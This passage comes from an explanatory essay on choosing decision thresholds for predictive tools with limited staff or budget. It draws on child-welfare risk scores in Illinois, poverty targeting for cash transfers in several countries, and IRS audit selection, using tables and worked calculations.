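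The Office of the Inspector General argued that the ratings should have prompted the department to consider taking cases to court or paying for more services. That criticism is fair, because the department passed on the warnings without acting on them. If managers believed the 90% figure, one visit a month was indefensible, and if they didn't, they should not have sent it to caseworkers. But taking all 4,100 children's cases to court would have been a mistake if, as seems likely, only a small share of the children would be seriously harmed.

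### Precision when the outcome is very rare

How small this share is depends on the number of serious injuries. The table assumes that the tool flags 4,100 of 150,000 cases and that each case is one child. The ceiling is the precision of a perfect model. The last column assumes a recall of 50%, which is close to what Allegheny County's tool achieved for foster care, but that tool flagged a much larger share of referrals.

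| Deaths and serious injuries in two years | Base rate | Ceiling on precision | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (deaths only) | 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 750 | 0.5% | 18% | 9% |
| 1,500 | 1.0% | 37% | 18% |
| 3,700 | 2.5% | 90% | 45% |

The first row is generous to the tool, because it assumes that DCFS had investigated the family of every child who died.

Raising the threshold improves precision, but not nearly enough when the outcome is very rare. The odds that a flagged child is a true case equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by recall / false positive rate, which is how many times as likely the tool is to flag a true case as another child. With a base rate of 0.1%, the odds in the population are 1 to 999. For half of the flagged children to be true cases, the tool would have to be 999 times as likely to flag a true case as another child. For 90% to be true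 cases, it would have to be about 9,000 times as likely.

Real tools have far lower ratios than this. Philadelphia's homicide forecast had a ratio of 6.4, and Allegheny's first default had one of about 2 for deaths and near-deaths. A threshold that flagged only a handful of children might reach a higher ratio, but it would miss almost all the deaths. Big Data Is Watching (2016), a blog critical of these tools, cites a "false positive" rate of more than 95% in a Los Angeles County experiment as evidence of failure. If that means fewer than 5% of flagged children came to harm, we should expect such a rate for a rare outcome, even from a fairly good model.

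Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what staff do after a flag. At a precision of 2%, 49 of every 50 flagged children will not be harmed. If an experienced reviewer only rereads the file and talks to the caseworker, each error of inclusion takes a few hours of work, and many people would accept 49 such errors for a chance to prevent a death. Few would accept removing 49 children from their homes for the same chance, but an alert that shows a 90% chance of death encourages removal.

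### Who was meant to receive the scores

Eckerd said it recommended that experienced professionals trained on its model, rather than front-line caseworkers, use the scores. These reviewers would go back over a case and work with the caseworkers to keep the child safe.

Part of the record supports Eckerd's account. Illinois DCFS's *2018 Child Abuse and Neglect Prevention Plan* (2018) describes a review of the investigations with the highest probability of a poor outcome, using a form that covers nine critical practices. The plan is dated ten months after the department dropped the tool, but it describes the review as still to come. Route Fifty's *Saving children, one algorithm at a time* (2016) conflicts with Eckerd's account, describing front-line staff reviewing the cases flagged by the same software in Oklahoma. That is a journalist's summary, and Eckerd may have recommended something else.

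In Illinois the alerts did reach caseworkers. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* blames both Eckerd and DCFS, and reports that the alerts should have gone to supervisors rather than to caseworkers untrained on the system. Even if Eckerd gave clear advice, it was a paid contractor throughout, and the confusing wording appeared on the portal that showed its scores.

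### The children without a high score

Eckerd said the results would have been different with accurate data, and DCFS acknowledged multiple errors in the data it had supplied. The Associated Press reports that the program did not link investigations of many children to cases involving their siblings or adults in the same home. Regulations also required DCFS to erase allegations that investigators judged unfounded. These gaps may explain why Semaj Crosby did not receive a high score, since the investigations in the year before her death concerned both her family and other people in the household.

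Bad data cannot explain the 4,100 high scores in the same way. Cleaner records might have changed which children scored 90 or above, but a 90% probability could not have been accurate for so many children.

Walker's view that the tool was not "predicting any of the bad cases" is a claim about recall, and a few well-known deaths are weak evidence for it. Even with a recall of 50%, the tool would have missed about 75 of 150 deaths, leaving newspapers plenty of missed deaths to report. But nothing shows that recall was that high. The department had both the scores and the records of the deaths, so it could have counted how many of the children who died had scored 90 or more.

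### A threshold based on the number of reviewers

To set the threshold from capacity, DCFS would have needed to know how many reviewers it had, how long a review took and how many children reached each score. If a reviewer completed four reviews a week for 46 weeks a year, one reviewer could have handled 368 cases in two years, almost exactly the number of children who scored 100 (369). Reviewing all 4,100 would have taken about 11 reviewers. Four reviewers could have handled 1,472 cases, about 1% of the total, so the threshold would have been the score that the top 1% of recent cases reached, somewhere between 90 and 100.

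Reviewers who also monitor families after the first review can take on fewer new families. If follow-up doubled the time per family, four reviewers could handle 736 families, and the threshold would have to rise again. The department would also have had to set aside staff time for whatever the reviewers recommended, such as weekly visits, or the shortage would have moved from the reviewers to the caseworkers.

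Nothing in the public record shows that DCFS made such a calculation. The *DCFS B.H. Implementation Plan*, filed in court in 2016, has a section on predictive analytics that covers Mindshare's contract and dashboards but gives no cut-off. The 2018 prevention plan refers only to the "highest probability," without giving a score or a number of reviewers. It is also unclear whether 90 was the official threshold for an alert. The Tribune and the inspector general both used that figure to describe the problem, but neither explained who chose it or why.

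In *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, Morisy (2016) asked the department for its instructions on using the software and any study of its accuracy. In January 2017, while caseworkers were still receiving alerts, the department sent a letter and two redacted contracts.

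## Cash transfers for poor households: a fixed budget and an eligibility line

A cash transfer programme with a fixed budget can cover more households by paying each one less, whereas a reviewer who can read four case files a week cannot read eight. With $100 million, a government can pay a million households $100 each or half a million households $200 each. The threshold therefore determines both which households get money and how much each one gets.

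### Excess coverage and failure

In social policy, the two kinds of error are called E-mistakes and F-mistakes, the names used in *Two errors of targeting* (Cornia and Stewart, 1993). Cornia and Stewart had studied food programmes in nine countries and found that most of the faults were of these two kinds. An E-mistake (excess coverage) is giving food to people the programme is not meant for, and an F-mistake (failure of the prime objective) is missing people it is meant for.

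Researchers now usually call them inclusion error (1 − precision) and exclusion error (1 − recall). *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) and *Predicting Poverty* instead calculate inclusion error as the share of non-poor households that receive transfers. A universal programme has an inclusion error of 100% by that measure, whereas by the usual measure its inclusion error is the share of the population that is not poor.

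### Predicting consumption from visible traits

Rich countries can check income through the tax system. But 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to pay income tax, so the government has no record of what they earn. Many governments instead use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from things an official can see.

In the procedure Hanna and Olken describe, researchers first survey a sample of households in detail, recording what they consume and own. No benefit depends on the answers, so people have little reason to lie. A regression on this sample gives a weight to each trait, such as the material of the roof, the number of rooms and whether there is a refrigerator. Officials then go door to door across the country and record the same traits. The weighted sum is the household's score, a prediction of its consumption. The government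 draws an eligibility line and pays every household whose score is below it, so a low score rather than a high one triggers action here.

The prediction is for the household as a whole. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) point out that household data may be a poor guide to how individual members live, so even a test that classified every household correctly could miss a poor person in a better-off home.

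Putting the eligibility line at the poverty line implies that missing a poor household is no worse than paying a non-poor one, a judgment few governments would make. A household's predicted consumption is in the middle of the range of consumption among households with the same traits. If errors in both directions are equally likely, a household predicted to be exactly at the poverty line has a 50% chance of being poor. The rule therefore sets a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of being poor, so a household with a 40% chance gets nothing.

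When few households are poor, such a rule selects too few of them. *A poor means test* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed proxy means tests with data from nine African countries and found that standard versions filter out the non-poor but also exclude many of the poor. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) gives their average errors as about 37% for inclusion and 72% for exclusion, so precision was about 63% and recall 28%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of households selected to poor households, here roughly 0.44. The tests selected fewer than half as many households as were poor, so they would have missed most of the poor even if every household selected had been poor.

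A government can correct part of this by moving the eligibility line above the poverty line or by changing the model. Brown and colleagues found that methods focused on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better. Quantile regression predicts a chosen point in the distribution of consumption instead of the average.

Errors in the consumption surveys also make the tests look more accurate than they are. *A very poor means test* estimates that, for a poverty line of $1.25 a day, targeting errors are 10% to 34% more frequent once survey errors are taken into account. The effect was small when the target was the poorest 30% of households, because survey errors hardly changed how households ranked. A programme that pays a fixed share of households is therefore easier to evaluate than one that pays households below a line set in dollars. Hello Baby also allocates its places by fixed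 share.

### When places equal the number of poor households

Suppose a village has 300 households. A hundred consume $1 per person per day and count as poor, another hundred consume $2, and the rest consume $4. A proxy means test ranks them in three bands of 100.

| Band | At $1 | At $2 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle scores | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Highest scores | 10 | 30 | 60 |

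If the programme pays the 100 households with the lowest scores, it pays 40 that are not poor and misses 40 that are. The two error rates are equal, at 40%, because there are as many places as poor households, so each place that goes to a non-poor household leaves out a poor one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If the programme has $150 a day for the village and pays each recipient household the same amount, it can pay 100 households $1.50 each, 200 households $0.75 or all 300 households $0.50. This example treats each household as one person to keep the sums simple.

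Counting errors cannot settle which is best, since it ignores the size of the payment. Hanna and Olken use a standard formula for welfare that gives more weight to people who have less. If a household consumes y and receives b, its welfare is

(y + b)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where a higher ρ gives more weight to the poorest. They set ρ at 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. The formula then reduces to −1 / (2 × (y + b)²). Dropping the minus sign turns it into a measure of hardship, which a good programme should make as small as possible. Without any payments, total hardship in the village is 65.6.

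| Households paid | Payment each | Inclusion error | Exclusion error | Hardship | Hardship if the test ranked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50 | 40% | 40% | 37.8 | **23.6** |
| 200 | $0.75 | 55% | 10% | **30.8** | 26.1 |
| 300 | $0.50 | 67% | 0% | 32.7 | 32.7 |

With a perfect ranking, the village should pay only the 100 poorest households. With the actual test it should pay 200, because the middle band contains 30 households at $1 that would otherwise get nothing. Paying everyone is worse than paying 200 but better than paying 100. A less accurate test is therefore a reason to pay more people, even though more recipients will not be poor.

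In general, adding a household to the list is worthwhile as long as the payment does that household more good, on average, than the same money does when spread over everyone already on the list. For a household just above the line, that condition is

expected gain from receiving b > b × average value of an extra dollar to current recipients.

The right-hand side corresponds to the shadow price of capacity for investigators. An error of inclusion reduces the payments to poor households on the list. The eligibility line is in the right place when the two sides are equal.

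### Indonesia and Peru

Hanna and Olken applied this method to survey data on 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a regression to half of each sample, using the 82 traits in Indonesia's official test and the 72 in Peru's, then predicted consumption for the other half. The predictions explained between 53% and 66% of the variation. The target group was households below 1.5 times the poverty line in Indonesia and below the poverty line in Peru.

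To reach 80% of the target group, the governments would have to pay 22% to 31% of the households outside it. In Indonesia, where a third of households are in the target group, 36% to 44% of recipients would then be outside it.

Hanna and Olken then fixed the budget at about $1.83 billion a year for Indonesia and $274 million for Peru, in line with an existing programme in each country. For every possible eligibility line, they divided the budget equally among the households below it and added up welfare across all households, including those that got nothing. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

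| At the line with the highest welfare | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, share of households | 33% | 28% |
| Share paid | about 19% | about 18% |
| Exclusion error | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| Inclusion error, as a share of the non-target group | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Inclusion error, as a share of recipients | about 26% | about 26% |

The best programme in each country misses more than half of its target group, but exclusion error alone is a misleading measure of its value. At 19% coverage, each recipient gets about five times as much as under a universal payment, and most of the gain comes from the very poorest households, which the test is most likely to select. The results were similar when Hanna and Olken set ρ at 1 or 5.

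Paying everyone gave much lower welfare than targeting. Not having to survey households would add only 0.8% a year to the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Hanna and Olken conclude that even a programme that looks badly targeted can do more good than a universal one with the same budget.

Hanna and Olken cite Indonesia's 2008 cash transfer, for which other researchers calculated an inclusion error of 34%. That figure probably has a different denominator from theirs. The programme aimed to cover about a third of the population, so if it had paid 34% of the non-poor, it would have been no better than a lottery. If 34% of the recipients were non-poor, the figure on Hanna and Olken's scale would be about 17%. This is still well above the inclusion error at their best eligibility line, so their conclusion stands, but the programme was closer to that result than they suggest.

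### Phone records in Togo

A proxy means test needs a recent survey of the whole population, which Togo did not have when COVID-19 arrived. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people through their mobile phones. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital. The government then wanted to extend it to the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, and had enough money for 29% of those who registered there.

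Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped to choose the recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in September 2020 and estimated each person's consumption with a short proxy means test. They trained a model to predict that estimate from hundreds of features of the person's phone records, such as the number of contacts, calls at night and the places the person called from. The model scored every subscriber, including those they had not surveyed, and the programme paid those with the lowest scores.

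In the evaluation, the poor are the poorest 29% and each method selects 29% for payment, so inclusion and exclusion errors are equal. The paper defines inclusion error inconsistently, once as a share of poor people and once as a share of recipients, but this doesn't affect the results because the two groups are the same size. The table shows the error rates for the rural programme and for a hypothetical national one, which Aiken and colleagues tested on 4,171 households from an earlier survey.

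| Method | Rural programme | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Full proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Phone records, machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |

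The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poor. Its accuracy was 69%, slightly below the 71% the government would have achieved by paying nobody.

Compared with choosing by area, the model cut the error rate by 13% to 21% in the rural programme and by 4% to 9% nationally. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives 4% to 21% for the rural programme, but that range combines the rural and national results. The review also describes a study in Afghanistan in which a phone model ranked a random ultra-poor household below a random other household 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a list of assets and 71% for measured consumption.

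The rural survey did not measure consumption, so Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with another prediction, which explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. Some people whom the phone model seemed to select wrongly may therefore have been poor, and some whom it seemed to select correctly may not have been.

The exclusion error also depends on the choice of poverty line. In the phone survey, 76% of people were below the international line of $1.90 a day. A programme that pays 29% of people can reach at most 38% of those below that line, however good its model, so its exclusion error would be at least 62%.

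### The people who never reached the threshold

The 53% error rate applies only to people with an active phone. To be paid, a person also had to have a voter card, hear about the programme and register through a menu on the phone. Aiken and colleagues estimated the share of people who got through each step.

| Step | Share who got through |
|---|---|
| Voter card | 83–98% |
| Access to a phone | 50–85% |
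| Recent use of the SIM card | 72–97% |
| Attempt to register | 35–46% |
| Successful registration | 72% |
| Selection by the model, if poor | 47% |

If the steps were independent, the programme would have paid between 4% and 13% of the poor. The true share should be higher because the obstacles overlap. Someone without a voter card is less likely to have a phone, for example, and the model found 61% of the poor among people who had a voter card and registered. Even so, more people were missed because they never tried to register than because the model scored them wrongly, and a better threshold would not have helped those who never tried.

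Among phone owners, the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in the 2018–19 survey only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, so this comparison misses most of women's disadvantage.

The model also needs recent data. When Aiken and colleagues used a model or phone records about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over choosing recipients by area.

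They drew welfare curves like those of Hanna and Olken for a budget of $4 million and 154,238 registrants. Equal payments to everyone would have been about $26 each, while paying only 29% of registrants would have allowed about $89 each. Every method they tested gave higher welfare than the universal payment when the number of recipients was well chosen. In the rural programme, the phone model gave the highest welfare.

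### Spending on data or on payments

A programme can spend part of its budget on better predictions. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households in part of southern Bangladesh, where a programme paid about $300 to each of 22,000 households. A proxy means test was the most accurate, followed by phone records and then meetings in which neighbours ranked one another.

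The proxy means test was also expensive, because someone has to visit every household, including those that will get nothing. Phone records gave higher welfare when the budget was small compared with the number of households to screen. One estimate, which combines these results with data on programmes around the world, is that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. So a model that makes more errors can be the better choice if it leaves more money for payments.

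Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated this choice with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them below the poverty line. Surveying a household costs $13 and a payment is $100, both adjusted for local prices. If the goal is to pay as many poor households as possible, a typical programme that surveys 20% of households and pays 5% divides its budget about right. If the goal is welfare, measured with the same formula as in Indonesia and Peru, the programme should move money from payments to surveys, because it then matters how poor each recipient is and a finer ranking is more useful.

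When they also varied the size of the payment, the best plan with a small budget was to make large payments to few households. Above a certain budget, the best plan jumped to smaller payments for many more households. This jump disappeared when the programme could also choose how many households to survey. An eligibility line that was right for a small pilot may therefore be wrong for a national programme.

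### How many non-poor households to pay

*Predicting Poverty* says that exclusion error clearly matters more for reducing poverty, that inclusion error may also matter when the budget is tight, and that the weights on the two errors are a matter of preference. The welfare calculation replaces those weights with a judgement about how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household, which makes some inclusion errors look much less serious than others. With ρ at 3, a dollar given to a household 10% above the poverty line does about 75% as much good as a dollar given to one at the line, and a dollar given to a household at twice the line does 12.5% as much. An inclusion error of 40% could therefore be a minor waste or a large one, depending on how far above the line the wrongly included households are.

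Supporters of wider coverage also argue that it can increase the budget, because voters may pay more for a programme that benefits them. Hanna and Olken accept this point. In the invented village, a universal programme would match the best targeted one if its budget were about 10% larger. Hanna and Olken's case for narrow targeting depends on how much real budgets grow with coverage, which they do not estimate. The case is strongest for an emergency programme with a fixed budget, such as Novissi, and weaker for a permanent programme that has to win support in every election.

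An eligibility line can also be unfair to households with similar incomes, by paying some and not others. Hanna and Olken compared each household with others within five percentiles of its income. At eligibility lines with inclusion errors of 30% to 40%, about 20% of these similar households in Peru and 30% in Indonesia were treated differently. The problem disappears when a programme pays everyone and shrinks as the programme gets very small, so it is most serious for lines in the middle.

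People who miss out can rarely check whether the decision was correct, because governments keep the formula secret to prevent manipulation. In Colombia, reported scores bunched just below the eligibility line as people learned the formula. Governments can still disclose who is eligible. In an Indonesian experiment, the government mailed identification cards to households eligible for subsidised rice. These households received 26% more of the rice than eligible households in villages where only the village head had the list.

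Some measures reduce inclusion errors without moving the eligibility line. In another Indonesian experiment, households had to apply in person, which took about three hours, instead of waiting for an official to visit. Better-off households mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test, and the recipients were about 20% poorer than those chosen by automatic screening. A complicated application form can backfire, though, because it deters people who read poorly.

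A programme can also pay different amounts to different households. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* uses an estimate of each household's income, and the uncertainty of that estimate, to work out how far below the poverty line the household is likely to be. It then sets payments as close to those gaps as the budget allows. A household near the line gets a small payment instead of everything or nothing, so a small error in its score changes its payment only slightly. Most governments pay a single amount because it is easier to explain, but they can get part of the benefit by running several programmes with different eligibility lines. Indonesia, for example, gives conditional cash transfers to roughly the poorest 7% to 10% of households and subsidised health insurance to roughly the poorest 40%.

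## Tax audits in the United States: capacity counted in hours

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, and some audits take much longer than others. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, counted about 780,000 audits among 148 million returns for 2014, or 0.5%. Roughly 70% of audits take place by mail. In these audits, the IRS asks for proof of a few items and generally disallows them if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Examiners handle more complicated returns in person. Auditing someone who claims the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, takes examiner time worth about $23 on average. If the claimant also has substantial business income, the average is about $370.

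The IRS keeps its selection rules secret. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes audit selection as a mixture of statistical scores, automatic flags and tips. The longest-running score, the Discriminant Function (DIF), ranks returns by how likely an audit is to lead to a significant change. The IRS's no-change rate, the share of audits that change nothing, equals 1 − precision.

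### Three ways to rank returns

Ranking tax returns by their chance of error leaves out how much money is at stake. A return with an 80% chance of a $1,000 error has an expected error of $800, while one with a 30% chance of a $20,000 error has an expected error of $6,000. If every audit took the same time, the IRS should audit the second return first.

Suppose the second audit takes 10 hours. In that time, an examiner could complete five 2-hour audits that recover $2,000 each, or $10,000 in total. The table shows all three kinds of return, assuming that the $800 audit takes an hour.

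| Return | Chance of error | Size of error | Expected recovery | Hours | Recovery per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $1,000 | $800 | 1 | $800 |
| B | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | 10 | $600 |
| C | 50% | $4,000 | $2,000 | 2 | $1,000 |

Ranking by probability gives the order A, C, B. Ranking by expected amount gives B, C, A, and ranking by expected amount per hour gives C, A, B.

When hours are the limit, the third ranking recovers the most money, by the same swapping argument as for investigations of equal length. Moving an hour from an audit that recovers $600 an hour to one that recovers $800 gains $200. The shadow price of an hour, λ, is the recovery per hour of the last audit on the list. The rule is to audit a return when p × A ≥ λ × h, where p is the probability of error, A is the size of the error and h is the number of hours the audit takes.

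A needless audit also costs the taxpayer time and worry. If that burden is worth b, the gain from an audit is p × A − (1 − p) × b, and the rule becomes

p ≥ (λ × h + b) / (A + b).

So each return has its own threshold on the probability of error. The threshold rises with the length of the audit and falls with the amount at stake. If the agency had hours to spare, λ would be zero and the rule would reduce to the cost threshold, with r = A / b. With λ at $700 and b at zero, return A needs a probability of 70%, and returns B and C need 35%. The agency should audit A and C but not B.

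Ranking audits by recovery per hour can lead a very small office to choose the wrong one. If an examiner has 10 hours left and must choose between a 2-hour audit worth $2,000 and a 10-hour audit worth $9,000, the ranking puts the 2-hour audit first, which may leave 8 hours unused. Unused hours like these hardly matter in an agency with thousands of examiners.

Examiners are not interchangeable. If the staff who process mail audits cannot audit a partnership, the agency has two separate stocks of hours, each with its own λ. Managers can compare the two values to decide whom to hire or train, but not to decide which returns to audit this month. Black and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail and 25% to 40% of those who audit in person.

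### Probability against amount

Black and colleagues tested the rankings on about 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and audited thoroughly. They counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200. They trained their models on three quarters of the returns, applied them to the rest and scaled the results up to the whole country. For each model, they selected the top 0.644% of taxpayers, about 1.1 million audits a year. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

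| Model | Ranks by | No-change rate | Revenue | Examiner cost | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, similar to DIF | Probability | 12.8% | $6.1bn | $0.21bn | about $29 |
| Random forest | Probability | 3.5% | $3.1bn | $0.08bn | about $38 |
| Random forest | Amount | 23.3% | $10.2bn | $0.50bn | about $20 |
| Perfect knowledge | Amount | 0% | $29.4bn | $0.33bn | about $89 |

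The random forest that ranked taxpayers by probability of error had a precision of 96.5%, the highest of the three real models, but recovered the least money. It chose mostly lower-middle and middle-income taxpayers and none from the top fifth. Errors are easier to predict on those returns, although random audits show that both the rate and the size of errors are highest at the top of the income distribution. When the same kind of model predicted the amount of the error instead, it selected more high-income taxpayers and revenue more than tripled, even though nearly a quarter of the audits found nothing. An agency that compared these models only by their no-change rates would therefore choose one that recovers less money.

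Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million for examiners' time, which they estimated the IRS spent in a typical year. They estimated the cost of each audit from the pay and recorded hours of examiners on similar returns. The most expensive group of audits, in the top tenth of incomes, cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest.

| Model | Revenue, ranked by prediction alone | Revenue, ranked by prediction per dollar of cost |
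|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | $2.3bn | $18.8bn |
| Random forest, probability | $3.7bn | $19.0bn |
| Random forest, amount | $2.2bn | $21.1bn |

Dividing each model's predictions by audit cost raised revenue at least fivefold, and almost all the audits then went to people on low incomes. Without this step, the model that predicted amounts did worst because a few expensive audits used up the budget.

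The gain comes from doing many more audits. If they cost $23 each, $125 million would pay for about 5.4 million, nearly five times the number in the first table. The no-change rate was 35%, so about 1.9 million people would have an audit that changed nothing, compared with roughly 260,000 when the same model chose 1.1 million returns by amount. The revenue estimate is also probably too high, because it comes from research audits that check almost every line of a return, while the cost estimate comes from ordinary audits, many of which check one or two items by mail.

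### Which underreporting to look for

The choice of what to predict also affects which racial groups the IRS audits. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated the gap in audit rates with one method that should understate it and another that should overstate it, and checked this using North Carolina voter records that list race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

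Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the EITC. By the lower estimate, the audit rate in this group was 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS audited them more often than others even when the underreported amounts were similar.

Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same share of EITC claimants, 1.45%. Some rules ranked returns by total underreported tax. Others ranked them only by overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. They tested each rule with the true amounts and with predicted amounts.

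| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Returns with any underreporting | Mean underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |

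The two predictive rules are almost equally precise, but the gap between the groups reverses from one rule to the other. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for credit overclaims, and its actual audit rates are close to those in the last row.

Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different errors. Audits found a wrongly claimed dependant on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues attribute the difference partly to lower marriage rates and rules that stop people claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest errors come from people who hide so much business income that they seem to qualify for the credit, and relatively few of them are Black. A credit overclaim cannot exceed the maximum credit, but there is no such limit on hidden income.

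The objective explains only part of the gap. Ranking by true credit overclaims gives a gap of 1.08 points, compared with 1.96 in the actual audits and 1.75 with predicted overclaims. Prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, birth certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack the father's details, which the IRS uses to check who can claim a child.

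Selecting returns by total underreporting (the total rule) instead of by errors in credits (the credit rule) would take more staff time. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Audits of these returns cost $370 each and other audits cost $23, so the average cost would rise from about $33 to $345. Each audit would find about $4,200 more and cost about $310 more, a return of more than 13 to 1 on the extra spending. But audits find about $178 per dollar of examiner time under the credit rule and about $29 under the total rule, so a strict ranking by revenue per hour would favour many of the cheaper audits. The total rule stays well ahead when examiner costs are subtracted from the money found, but the credit rule is ahead when the money found is divided by those costs. Elzayn and colleagues report that the racial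 pattern stays largely the same when selection accounts for the higher cost of business audits.

### Audits chosen at random

An agency that audits only high-scoring returns never learns what it misses in the others. Allegheny County has the same problem with the reports its hotline staff close. The IRS can avoid this by also auditing some returns at random.

Suppose an agency receives a million returns, audits the 10,000 with the highest scores and finds errors in 8,000. Precision is 80%. To estimate recall, the agency audits 1,000 of the other 990,000 returns at random and finds errors in 120. That suggests about 118,800 returns with errors below the threshold, and a recall of 8,000 / 126,800, or 6.3%. Given sampling error, recall is probably between 5.4% and 7.5%. The random audits also show whether the errors below the threshold are small or large.

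*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS's National Research Program audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. The IRS uses the results in its official estimate of unpaid tax and to train the DIF score. Both studies of the distribution of audits also relied on these results. Even these audits miss some evasion, especially at high incomes. They also put honest people through an unusually thorough examination, and critics would rather the IRS spent the time on returns it suspects.

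Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there is. They treated past research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it learned the results a year later. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much tax each return underreports.
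2. The program sorts the returns into bins by predicted amount.
3. It draws returns at random, with a higher chance for bins with higher predictions. It can also take the very highest predictions automatically.
4. To estimate the total, it gives each audited return a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so a return with a 1 in 50 chance stands for 50 returns.

They compared it with simpler rules over 20 simulated runs. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of mean underreporting, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation across runs.

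| Selection rule | Tax found | No-change rate | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, with one in ten at random | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

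The second version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, with little bias but 1.7 times the spread. Combining bias and spread, its estimate would typically be off by about 25%, compared with about 19% for choosing only the highest predictions and 10% for the rule that picks one in ten audits at random. The biased estimates were therefore closer to the truth with only 600 audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider them unacceptable, because US agencies have to produce statistically valid estimates and there is no guarantee of how far off a biased one is. The spread also shrinks with more audits. If it falls with the square root of the number of audits, as in an ordinary random sample, it would be about 5% with 15,000 audits.

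They also tried adding a bonus for returns on which the model was uncertain. This led to more audits of people with incomes above $1 million but did not recover more tax. Uncertainty was highest for the highest incomes, and auditing those returns did not necessarily improve the model much.

### Fewer examiners and new models

The IRS hired examiners in 2023 and 2024 and then lost more than it had gained. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* gives figures from a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Examination and collection staff rose from 20,098 to 27,217 in fiscal year 2024, then fell to 19,612 by the end of fiscal year 2025 and to 17,517 by January 2026. The IRS began 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000.

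Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that about a third of revenue agents and a third of tax examiners left in the year to January 2026. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed, which usually brings in the most enforcement revenue, started no new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. This had the same effect as setting the division's threshold above every return's score.

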